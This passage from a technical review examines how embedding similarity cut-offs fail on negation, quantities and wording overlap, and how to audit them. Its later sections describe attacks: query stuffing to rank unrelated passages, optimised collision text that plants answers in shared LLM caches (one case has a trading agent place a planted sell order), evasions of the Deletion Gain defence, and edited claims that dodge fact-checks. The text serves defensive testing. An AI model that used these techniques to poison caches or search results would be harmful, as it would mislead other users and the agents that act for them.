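| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Give a dose to people whose chest feels tight |

Each high-overlap version and the original have 13 distinct words between them and share 9, so $J \approx 0.69$. Each low-overlap version shares only "chest" with the original, so $J \approx 0.05$. Within each column, the number of shared words can't explain a difference in scores. PAWS, whose pairs all have high overlap, covers only the left column.

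The test set has 80 pairs, made from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task is to decide whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias matched the overlaps without running any encoder (the model that produces the vectors), so the choice of pairs couldn't favour a particular encoder. An earlier set written by hand had failed the check for equal overlap.

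Frias then scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders. Some configurations differed only in the number of dimensions kept or in the short prefix added to each text.

### What the scores track

Frias summarised the scores with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match:

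$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-} \mathbb{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-],$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of matches and non-matches, and ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that every non-match outscores every match. In the global warming example, Truong and colleagues also scored "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real", at 0.72. The one match, at 0.78, beats this non-match but loses to the "hoax" sentence at 0.81, so the AUROC is 0.5.

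The nine configurations gave very different results depending on which pairs Frias compared.

| Comparison | AUROC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Low-overlap restatements against high-overlap reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Same against opposite decision, at similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High against low overlap, for the same type of decision | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The top row shows results for a test set written in the natural way. Each task has ten matches and ten non-matches, which gives 100 comparisons. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the match scored lower than the non-match in all 100. In the middle row, where overlap was equal, the ranking was usually better than chance, so it would be wrong to conclude from the top row alone that embeddings represent negation backwards.

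The best encoders did quite well on the hardest version of this comparison, in which both the reversals and the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original. BGE reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the hypothesis task and 0.79 on the instruction task, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.82. Both are openly available. So embeddings can capture a reversal, although their similarity scores depend much more on wording.

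Real inputs include both high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, so a single cut-off has to compromise between them. The best cut-off for high-overlap pairs differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264.

Frias also tested five cut-offs taken from existing software and published advice: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. The measure was balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{accepted matches}}{\text{all matches}} + \frac{\text{rejected non-matches}}{\text{all non-matches}}\right),$$

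which is 0.5 for a system that accepts everything. Across all 90 combinations of configuration, cut-off and task, it ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

### A deployed check that caught nothing

Frias also tested a check already in use in an agent system, which raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. The check caught none of the 56 edits Frias gave it that broke the meaning of an instruction. The change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608.

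The cut-off was too low. Every harmful edit scored at least 0.832, and the check accepted all of them along with all 15 faithful rewrites. Raising the cut-off would have helped little, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, and any cut-off low enough to accept all of them also accepts the reversal, which scored 0.9608. Even with the best cut-off for the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one set of edits and 0.550 on the other.

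Frias's project produced the earlier set of 26 harmful edits and 5 faithful rewrites. A separate writing session, with no access to the project's data or code, produced the later set of 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites. The table shows how well the scores ranked faithful rewrites above each kind of harmful edit.

| Harmful edit | AUROC, earlier set | AUROC, separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened, as from "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
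| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The check did worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. The low figures show that it fails on the kinds of rewrite it was likely to receive. We can't conclude from them that the encoder ignores "must", because there were few examples and the faithful rewrites often changed more words than the harmful edits did.

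LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used software libraries, had similar problems with their default cut-offs on Frias's pairs. LlamaIndex's answer grader, with a cut-off of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's filter for redundant documents, with a cut-off of 0.95, dropped one of two conflicting documents in 20% to 90% of cases. None of the four software test suites that Frias read contained a pair with similar wording and opposite decisions.

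### Repairs that failed on separately written data

Frias tried three repairs on the same two sets of edits. In the table, 0.5 is chance.

| Repair | Earlier set | Separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the best encoders in the balanced test | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine similarity and lexical overlap in one formula | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI cross-encoder instead (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

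The formula came from a logistic regression fitted to the balanced pairs. Frias had predicted that it would score at least 0.70 on the separate set. It probably failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between writing sessions. In the earlier set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while the harmful edits averaged about 0.65, so overlap helped to tell them apart. In the separate set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.06 and 0.79. A team that had tested the formula only on its own examples would have expected it to work.

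The NLI result is less conclusive. Its 95% confidence interval on the separate set is 0.36 to 0.71, so this cross-encoder may be somewhat better than chance. It is also only one model, and a stronger one could do better.

Other researchers need to replicate the whole study. It is a preprint by a single author, with ten pairs per cell of the two-by-two design and labels from one annotator. The pairs all come from one language model and are mostly short software and clinical instructions. The separate writing session was not the work of an independent person. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end. These limitations don't affect the argument about overlapping scores, but they leave it uncertain how often scores overlap in other systems.

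### Changed entities, attributes and relations

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used a much larger test, though they didn't balance overlap. Each item is a triplet of an original text $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$, which shares many words with the original but means something else. The test succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

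$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\, \text{dist}(p,d)\}\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triplets and dist is the distance between two vectors scaled to length 1. For such vectors, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine similarity. Random distances would succeed a third of the time, because each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be the closest.

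Two of the models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model based on Gemma 3, were trained to produce embeddings. They did almost perfectly on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements in which the distractor usually names a different person or thing. For example, "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from".

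The models did much worse on image captions from the SugarCrepe++ dataset when only an attribute or a relation changed. One caption describes people near a table with open pizza boxes, and its distractor says the boxes are closed. In another, a motorcycle is parked inside a building, and the distractor puts it outside. The models did best when the main object changed. A team that tests its system only with different names or products could therefore get good results from a matcher that still confuses "inside" with "outside".

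The distractors share more words with the original than the paraphrases do, so these failures show that wording outweighs attributes and relations in the similarity score, as in Frias's unbalanced comparison. The vectors may still contain information about attributes and relations.

Passing the triplet test is also not enough for a system with a cut-off. Suppose the paraphrase scores 0.90 and the distractor 0.85 in one triplet, and the scores are 0.80 and 0.70 in another. The model ranks the paraphrase first in both, but any cut-off low enough to accept the second paraphrase also accepts the first distractor. The test is suitable for a search engine that ranks candidates for one query, but a cache or a duplicate filter needs scores that are comparable across queries.

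Embedding models can misjudge numbers even when they only have to rank answers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. For this question, the answers were "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The models ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B got 69.9% right for percentages written with the % sign but only 52.3% for four-digit whole numbers.

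This task requires a model to work out that 20 is more than 15. The result suggests that a search for "over 15%" will return figures both above and below 15%. It is little evidence of whether a model would separate "120 mg" from "180 mg", because noticing that two numbers differ is easier than working out which is larger.

### Inserting "not" and shuffling documents

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, measured the effect of negation without any labelled pairs. A program inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at a random place in each sentence, and an encoder compared the result with the original. Both edits add one word, so a difference in similarity should come from which word it is. Keuren and colleagues plotted the two sets of similarities as curves, which they call concept separation curves, and measured how far the curves overlap:

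$$O = \sum_i \min(f_i, g_i),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the shares of article and "not" insertions with similarity $i$. An $O$ of 0 means that the curves don't overlap, and 1 means that they are identical.

| Encoder | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Short Dutch web text | All Dutch web text | All English web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
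| MPNet (English) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The overlap also limits how accurate any cut-off can be. If both edits are equally common, the best possible rule picks the more likely edit at each similarity, which gives an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \max(f_i, g_i) = 1 - \frac{O}{2}.$$

A rule based on GroNLP's scores could therefore identify the inserted word in up to 99% of the skill descriptions. On English web text, the limit is about 72% with LaBSE and about 52% with MPNet.

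Like Frias's balanced test, these results show that some encoders separate a reversal from a harmless edit of the same size and others barely do. They also show that the same encoder can do well on short phrases and worse on longer text. But inserting an article is a much smaller change than rewording a sentence, so a low $O$ doesn't show that a cut-off would accept real paraphrases. Many of the insertions also make the sentence ungrammatical, and the encoders are older ones.

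MPNet's result in particular needs checking. Keuren and colleagues report a group of similarities near −1 after adding a single word, and suspect that the model reacts to shifted word positions. Such low scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.72 to 0.81 that Truong and colleagues got from an MPNet model for sentences that differ much more.

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five commercial embedding models on news articles, laws and biomedical papers. In its robustness test, a document should be most similar to a copy with surface damage, such as random capital letters or missing characters, less similar to its summary, and least similar to a copy with changed meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.011 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to 0.319 for Google's gemini-embedding-001. Levenshtein ratio, which compares only characters, scored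 0.333.

These scores are hard to interpret. The main text defines robustness as the share of documents for which the whole expected order holds, but the appendix averages three separate comparisons. If one comparison always came out as expected and the other two never did, the score would be 0 under the main text's definition and 0.333 under the appendix's. Several results are very close to 0.333, which suggests that Goel and colleagues used the average.

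The changes of meaning in *SAGE* also include shuffled words and sentences as well as negation. A long article with its sentences shuffled still contains all its information, while a summary leaves most of it out, so a model that ranks the shuffled copy above the summary isn't clearly wrong. *SAGE* supports the general point that similarity scores don't reliably reflect changes in meaning, but it is weaker evidence about reversals of meaning than the tests that change one word at a time.

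### Negation and modality in the vectors

A similarity score can hide information that the vectors contain. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match captions with images. The difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" was about 31% as long as the vectors themselves, and it pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. The vectors therefore encoded "not", but the similarity score reflected it poorly. A classifier trained on both vectors might do better than a cut-off on the similarity score, though it couldn't recover anything that the encoder had discarded.

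Truong and colleagues report results on NevIR, a search benchmark in which two documents differ by a negation and each of two queries fits only one of them. A model succeeds if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but MPNet succeeded only 8.1% of the time. A model that ranks the same document first for both queries always fails, so MPNet's rankings probably depended little on which query it received.

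Modal words such as "must", "should" and "probably" need their own test pairs because the correct label depends on the application. When Truong and colleagues trained an encoder to handle negation better, they treated "I will probably go to school" as a match for "I will go to school". That may suit a search engine, but a system that checks whether rewritten safety rules are still binding should reject such a change.

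### How to audit a cut-off

The audit starts with a written rule for what the system should accept as a match. A team running an answer cache might require that the same answer be correct and complete for both questions, which is stricter than requiring that the questions be about the same subject.

The team then takes around 50 texts from its own traffic and writes four versions of each, as in Frias's design. The reversals should cover the changes that matter to its users, such as negations, weakened obligations, quantities and relations. To confirm the intended labels, readers who haven't seen them label the pairs themselves, and the team calculates each pair's word overlap. If the high-overlap matches share noticeably more or fewer words than the high-overlap non-matches, the team has to rewrite some of them. Someone who didn't build the system should write a second set, which the team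 puts aside until the end.

Next, the team scores the pairs with the exact configuration it will deploy, including any prefix and any reduction in dimensions. It should also check which scale the software uses. The 0.4 cut-off in the check that Frias examined was a limit on $1 - \cos(u,v)$, so it corresponds to a cosine of 0.60.

Two AUROC figures help explain the scores. One compares matches with non-matches within each overlap group, and the other low-overlap matches with high-overlap non-matches.

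| Within overlap groups | Low-overlap matches against high-overlap non-matches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Low | The scores mostly reflect wording, so try another encoder |
| High | Low | The encoder notices the change, but wording outweighs it, so one cut-off won't work |
| High | High | A single cut-off may work |

Small test sets make these figures uncertain. With ten pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for BGE's AUROC of 0.90 ran from 0.73 to 1.00. Using 50 original texts instead of ten would shrink the margin of error by more than half. The four versions of one text aren't independent, so the team should count original texts, not pairs, when estimating uncertainty.

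If a cut-off looks feasible, the team calculates the rates of false matches and missed matches at every possible value, separately for each kind of change. It should also check how wide the range of acceptable cut-offs is, which *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) calls deployment robustness. If false matches stay below the team's limit at every cut-off from 0.85 to 0.92, a small shift in the traffic will do little harm. If only 0.91 works, that value probably fits only the test pairs.

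The team needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the encoder, because a cut-off chosen for one encoder may not work for another. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a cosine of 0.55 was a usable cut-off for the small encoder MiniLM, but with another encoder, gte-base, even randomly paired queries scored higher than that on average. The researchers raised the cut-off to 0.85 for gte-base, which had the same position among its nearest-neighbour scores as 0.55 had among MiniLM's. They note that this makes the two settings comparable but doesn't show that either one returns correct answers.

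Finally, the team applies the chosen cut-off, unchanged, to the pairs it had set aside. If false matches rise sharply, the cut-off depended on how the original writers phrase things. The team can then use the similarity score only to find candidates, and have a cross-encoder or a language model compare both texts before the system accepts a match. This adds time and cost to each request. The new model also needs to pass the same pairs, since the NLI model that Frias tried looked good too until it was tested on separately written pairs.

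## Testing against someone who writes one of the texts

A cut-off that works on ordinary traffic can still fail when one of the texts comes from someone who gains from a wrong decision. Honest users run into a matcher's weaknesses by chance, but an attacker can search for them, choose which question or claim to target, and repeat a trick once it works. Testing for this starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker controls, knows and wants.

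| Matcher | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | One passage in the collection | The query or its subject, but not how the model works | Unrelated content near the top of the results |
| Shared answer cache | The questions they send to the service | A question that others are likely to ask, and a public embedding model | Other users to receive an answer the attacker planted |
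| Fact-check finder | The wording of a claim they post | The original claim | No match with the fact-check that refutes it |

### Unrelated content in search results

Stuffing web pages with search terms is an old way to raise their ranking. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested whether it still works on newer models. They put the query into a passage about something else or into a string of random words. They also added an unrelated sentence to a passage that answered the query. For this second attack, the attacker can use a passage that already ranks well or have a language model write one.

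The queries came from two years of a search competition, and the collection had 8.8 million web passages. Embedding models ranked the manipulated passage against the whole collection. Rerankers ranked it against only 100 passages from a keyword search, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the embedding models' rates. Language models acting as judges scored each passage from 0 to 3. For four of the eleven models, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the manipulated passage first or gave it a 3. All the insertions are at the start of the passage.

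| Model | Query three times, unrelated passage | Query three times, random words | Unrelated sentence, relevant passage | Unrelated sentence, passage written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large (embedding model) | 12.0 | 38.6 | 8.7 | 35.7 |
| MonoT5-large (reranker) | 27.2 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 0.4 |

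Repeating the query almost never fooled the judges, but it often fooled the embedding model and the reranker. The latter two did worse on random words than on real passages, perhaps because random words have no subject to compete with the query. GPT-4o is usually the stronger judge, but it gave many more top scores than the other judge to passages with an unrelated sentence.

Not all of these results are clear errors. The judges' instructions define a 2 as an answer that may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which describes a relevant passage with an unrelated sentence quite well. GPT-4o gave 97.9% of these passages at least a 2, but only the 53.2% that got a 3 are errors. The ranking models' results on passages written by GPT-4o are also hard to interpret, because such a passage may answer the query better than anything else in the collection, even with the extra sentence.

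The relevant passages from the collection give a cleaner test because each was the model's top result and the original stayed in the collection. The manipulated copy could therefore rank first only if the unrelated sentence raised its score. With the sentence at the end, the copy ranked first 10.7% of the time for BGE-large and 23.1% for a fine-tuned E5 model. A tester can run this check without labels, as a directional expectation test in which adding an unrelated sentence should never raise a passage's score.

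A website owner whose page already ranks fairly well needs to do even less. When Tamber and Lin added the query once to a passage in fifth place, it rose to first place 54.6% of the time with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. Offensive content also did little to keep passages out of first place. BGE-large ranked passages with a hateful sentence first 18.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for passages with an ordinary sentence of similar length.

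Defences helped only partly. On one year's queries, telling GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content cut the rate of top scores from 42.5% to 9.8%, averaged over different positions and numbers of inserted sentences. But the average gap between its scores and human ratings grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points. A classifier trained to recognise inserted queries and hateful sentences missed 26.3% of the passages with ordinary unrelated sentences. It also flagged 12.6% of the unmanipulated passages in a collection of financial questions and answers, possibly because of their informal language. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and no repeat on newer models has been found.

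### Why answer caches are open to collisions

When many customers share an answer cache, one customer's question can determine the answer another receives. An attacker can send a question that makes the language model give a harmful or false answer, and anyone who later asks a similar enough question receives that answer from the cache. The attacker doesn't need access to the cache's storage.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that this weakness comes from the purpose of the cache. They compare its vectors with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. In a secure hash function, changing one letter changes the code completely and unpredictably. An attacker therefore can't approach a chosen code step by step, and finding a second text with the same code (a collision) is very hard. A cache, by contrast, should give a reworded question a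 vector close to the original's. But if small changes in the text produce small changes in the vector, an attacker can keep adjusting a text until it matches.

They also derive a lower bound on wrong hits. Let $v$ be the share of incoming questions that a stored answer would answer correctly, and $h$ the share that the cache matches to it. Correct hits can't exceed $v$, so the share of hits that are wrong is at least

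$$1 - \frac{v}{h}.$$

If an answer is right for 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 2.5%, at least $1 - 2/2.5 = 20\%$ of the hits are wrong. When $h$ is no larger than $v$, every hit could be right as far as the bound shows. The bound also describes ordinary questions rather than ones an attacker has designed.

In principle, a key could tolerate rewording and still resist collisions if it changed exactly when the correct answer changed. No embedding model comes close to that, as the overlapping scores of matches and non-matches show, so the practical question is how easily an attacker can find a collision.

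In the experiments, the attacker didn't know the service's embedding model or its cut-off. They added machine-optimised text to a malicious request so that it would match a harmless question, and judged from the response time whether the cache had found a match. One version of the attack tested every candidate on the target service. The other tested candidates on a public embedding model and used the target only for a final check. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions for which the cache returned the planted answer.

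| Cache | Candidates tested on the target | Candidates prepared on a public model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| Azure API Management | 88.3 | 86.7 |

Without the attack, none of the harmless questions matched a planted entry, but the test used only 50 of them, with a cut-off of 0.8 for GPTCache. Hit rates fell gradually as the cut-off rose from 0.75 to 0.90.

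Keeping the embedding model secret offers limited protection. Text optimised on one of four public models also worked on a different one 50% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Adding a secret string to every question before computing its vector lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. A separate cache for each user would stop one user's entries from reaching another, but the service would lose the savings it gets when different people ask similar questions.

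The damage can go beyond a wrong answer when an agent acts on what the cache returns. In a demonstration with a trading agent, Zhang and colleagues planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a harmless question about market news, the cache returned that entry and the agent placed the order.

### Detecting planted entries with Deletion Gain

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, proposed a defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity*. They define a cache hit as valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the incoming question, including the facts, constraints and instructions it contains. This is stricter than requiring the two questions to mean the same thing. For example, if both questions ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the hit is invalid because the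 tallest is Mont Blanc.

The defence relies on a pattern in planted questions. To match other people's questions, a planted question has to contain a rewording of the one it targets. To produce a false answer, it has to contain something more, and removing that extra text should bring the rest closer to the incoming question. Deletion Gain measures this effect:

$$\text{DG} = \max_{s \in S} c(s) - c(k),$$

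where $k$ is the stored question, $S$ is a set of shortened versions of it, and $c(x)$ is the cosine similarity between a text $x$ and the incoming question. Each shortened version is an unbroken part of the stored question. The cache computes their vectors when it stores the question, so checking a hit takes only about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds.

The paper works through several examples, including these:

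| Stored question | Similarity, full question | Similarity, best shortened version | Deletion Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Samuel Blackwell died, with a false year added | 0.97411 | 0.99594 | +0.02183 |
| The name of John Adams's wife | 0.99580 | 0.99471 | −0.00109 |
| The longest English word, with "Please tell me" added | 0.93854 | 0.98608 | +0.04754 |

The threshold was below 0.003 in all three cases, so Deletion Gain flags the planted year and clears the ordinary rewording. It also flags the harmless "Please tell me", so the defence needs another test, the Answer Check, which looks for signs that the deleted text influenced the stored answer. One sign is a deleted word that appears in the answer but not in the incoming question, such as the year 1945 in the first example. Another is that the stored answer is noticeably less similar to the shortened question than to the full one. The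 cache rejects a hit only if Deletion Gain flags it and the Answer Check finds one of these signs. Deletion Gain alone wrongly flagged 48–94% of valid entries with harmless instructions, and adding the Answer Check lowered this to 6–13%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on about 2,400 planted entries from three kinds of attack. They set its thresholds to reject 5% of ordinary valid hits, and compared it with a stricter cut-off that also rejected 5%. An attack succeeds if the cache finds the planted entry, the defence accepts it and the stored answer is the one the attacker wanted. All figures are percentages.

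| Attack | Blocked by stricter cut-off | Blocked by the defence | Success, no defence | Success, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer worked into a short question | 24.0 | 82.0 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| False answer or instruction added to a question | 37.2 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 2.6 |
| Optimised collision text | 95.5 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 1.4 |

A stricter cut-off stopped nearly all the optimised collisions but let most of the fluent attacks through. A team that tests its cache only with machine-optimised text could therefore think it much safer than it is. The blocking rates include planted entries that would have failed anyway, so the drop in successful attacks is a better measure of protection.

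Models that read both questions didn't do better on the fluent attacks. An NLI cross-encoder that checked for entailment in both directions blocked about two-thirds of them. A language model blocked about 70% but took 4.4 seconds per hit. Adding the stored answer to its input made it flag 30% of valid entries with full confidence, so it could no longer block any attacks within the 5% limit.

### Attackers who know about the defence

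A defence may work only because the attacks in the test weren't designed to get around it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested Deletion Gain against attacks designed to evade it. Spreading the false answer through the question made it harder to isolate, and the defence blocked only 64.5% of these entries. But these entries no longer made the language model give the false answer, so the attack failed even without a defence.

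In a harder test, the attacker knew the decision rule and the thresholds, and saw the Deletion Gain scores of earlier attempts. The attacker made 12 attempts at each of 200 targets and got at least one past the defence for 67% of them. Even so, the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of targets, compared with 26.2% without the defence. The changes that made an entry harder to detect usually also made it harmless, and only 17 of the 1,360 attempts that got past the defence produced the false answer.

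The strongest attacker knew the exact wording of the future question and used the embedding model's gradients. The defence reduced this attacker's success rate on 48 targets from 58.7% to 8.7%, but an attacker who can choose among many questions needs only a few successes.

The defence is also less effective in some other settings. With the MiniLM embedding model, it blocked 70.5% of the short-question attacks. On QQP questions, it blocked 65% of similar attacks, compared with 51% for a stricter cut-off. It also assumes that the language model would answer any plain rewording of the target question correctly, and that the stored question contains everything the attacker wrote. Some chat services store only the last message of a conversation as the key, so an attacker can put the harmful part in an earlier message, which the defence doesn't check.

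### Edited claims in fact-checking

When a false claim spreads online, fact-checkers use a matcher to search their archive for an existing fact-check that applies. Attackers in search and caching gain from a false match, but someone who wants the claim to keep spreading gains from a missed one. That person can often cause a miss with edits that ordinary users also make.

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, studied six such edits: changes in capitalisation, typing errors, negation, replaced names, rewriting by a language model, and translation into other varieties of English. They distinguish these from adversarial attacks because they did not search for the most damaging edits. Their results are therefore closer to what a casual evader could achieve than to the worst case.

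GPT-4o made the edits and then judged whether the original fact-check still applied. In a human evaluation, every edit it had accepted was valid, but it had rejected nearly half of the valid ones. Some accepted kinds of edit still look doubtful. One changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", but a fact-check showing that Harvard published no such study wouldn't cover the new claim.

The measure is mean average precision over the top 20 results. If only one fact-check applies to a claim, the claim scores 1 when that fact-check comes first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third, and so on, and 0 when it isn't in the top 20. The table shows the change in the average, in hundredths, for three embedding models searching an archive of 14,231 short fact-checked claims.

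| Edit | MPNet | Sentence-T5-large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Many typing errors or slang | −8.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| One negation | +0.2 | −27.2 | −1.2 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 | −5.4 | −1.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Heaviest rewrite by a language model | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.7 |

These edits hardly affected the SFR model, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its advantage was smaller with full fact-checking articles, where replacing all the names lowered its score by 9.4 points. Having a language model rewrite the claims slightly helped all three models here, probably because it made the claims clearer.

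A negated claim should still match the original's fact-check, whereas a negated question in an answer cache should not match the original's answer. For example, "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" need the same fact-check, so the matcher should accept both. Magomere and colleagues suspect that Sentence-T5 fails here because its NLI training trained it to keep contradictory sentences apart, which would be useful for detecting a reversed instruction. A team therefore needs to decide how negation should affect matches in its own task before it can choose a model that handles negation well. The system also needs a later step to determine whether the fact-check supports or refutes the edited claim, or it could label a correction as false.

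Adding a reranker didn't remove the problem. It reduced the loss that negation caused for Sentence-T5-large to 18.5 points, but increased the loss for the SFR model from 1.2 to 6.4. Having GPT-4o rewrite each claim in a standard form before the search worked better for MPNet. Typing errors had lowered its score from 0.76 to 0.68, and the rewriting step raised it to 0.78. This step requires a language model call for every claim. I found no repeat of these tests on embedding models released since.

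An attacker who wants a false claim confirmed would write the evidence instead. In Tamber and Lin's experiments, inserting the query into unrelated text worked relatively well on two collections whose queries are claims about science and climate change. So a page that only repeats a claim could reach the top of the evidence. A fact-checking team should test whether its system then treats that page as support.

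### Which tests carry over from honest users

Many of the earlier tests remain useful because attackers exploit the same weaknesses that honest users run into. Query stuffing works on models that rely on lexical overlap, and HANS and PAWS measure that reliance. Planted cache entries work because the scores of matches and non-matches overlap, which the audit of the cut-off reveals. Typing errors and replaced names cause missed matches whether or not the changes are deliberate.

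Honest users can also cause more errors than attackers do. Zhang and colleagues replayed real prompts through a cache with a cut-off of 0.90. On prompts from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, 84.2% of the hits were invalid, and on a set of search queries 85.8% were, with no attacker involved. Their defence rejected 30.6% of the LMArena hits but only 3.5% of the search hits. About 5% of the valid search hits were among those rejected, so the share of invalid search hits that it caught was roughly

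$$\frac{3.5 - 0.05 \times 14.2}{85.8} \approx 3\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 35% for LMArena. An honest question that differs in one word often has no extra text to delete, so Deletion Gain is of little use there. A fix for honest errors may do almost nothing against attacks, and vice versa, so a team needs to measure the two separately.

Weighting errors by how often they occur doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker who discovers a change that appears once in 100,000 ordinary questions can use it every day. The team should instead record whether a search finds any working edit for a given target, and how many attempts that takes. The limit on attempts should reflect how many an attacker could make. Since collisions often transfer between embedding models, the limit should apply only to queries sent to the real system, and preparation on a public model should be unlimited.

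The rule for discarding invalid examples changes too. In an ordinary test, readers remove garbled sentences because they are little help in predicting how the matcher will perform. But nobody reads the questions stored in a cache, so garbled text that makes the cache return a planted answer is a real failure. People do see the attacker's text in search results and on social media, so gibberish is less likely to work there. The readers should therefore judge whether the attacker got what they wanted. For a cache, that means reading the answer the other user receives.

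## Finding the cause and retraining the model

When a matcher fails a test, the cause may be its training data or the model itself. If the data had hardly any pairs in which word order matters, adding a few hundred may fix the problem. If the model can't represent differences in word order, more examples won't help much and the team needs a different model. The team can often identify the cause with a short training experiment.

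### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes how to test a trained model's response to further training on a small number of adversarial examples. The tester first measures the model's accuracy on an ordinary test set and an adversarial one. The tester then trains the model further on adversarial examples that aren't in the test set, at most 1,000 in the paper. When accuracy on ordinary validation pairs hasn't improved for five passes through the examples, the tester stops training and measures both accuracies again.

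| Ordinary test set | Adversarial test set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to nearly the same level | A gap in the training data |
| No change | No change | A limit of the model |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may or may not rise | The two datasets differ in their labels or cues |

The share of the gap that closes is

$$g = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{o_0 - c_0},$$

where $o_0$ is the ordinary accuracy before the extra training, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the adversarial accuracies before and after it. If a matcher scores 88% on ordinary pairs and goes from 52% to 83% on adversarial ones, then $g = 31/36 \approx 86\%$.

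Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ESIM and Decomposable Attention on examples from five of the NLI stress tests by Naik and colleagues. One of these tests adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". On both, fine-tuning with 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between ESIM's accuracy on MNLI and on the stress test, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed high. Since 100 examples is less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training data, ESIM probably failed at first because the phrases were unfamiliar. Its original failures are therefore weak evidence that it can't handle negation.

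Extra training barely helped with misspellings or long premises, even for a version of ESIM that also reads individual characters. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on long premises before the extra training. The larger pretrained models that Aspillaga and colleagues tested in 2020 lost little on either test, so the limit came from the older models. A team that finds extra training barely helps should try another model before it collects more data.

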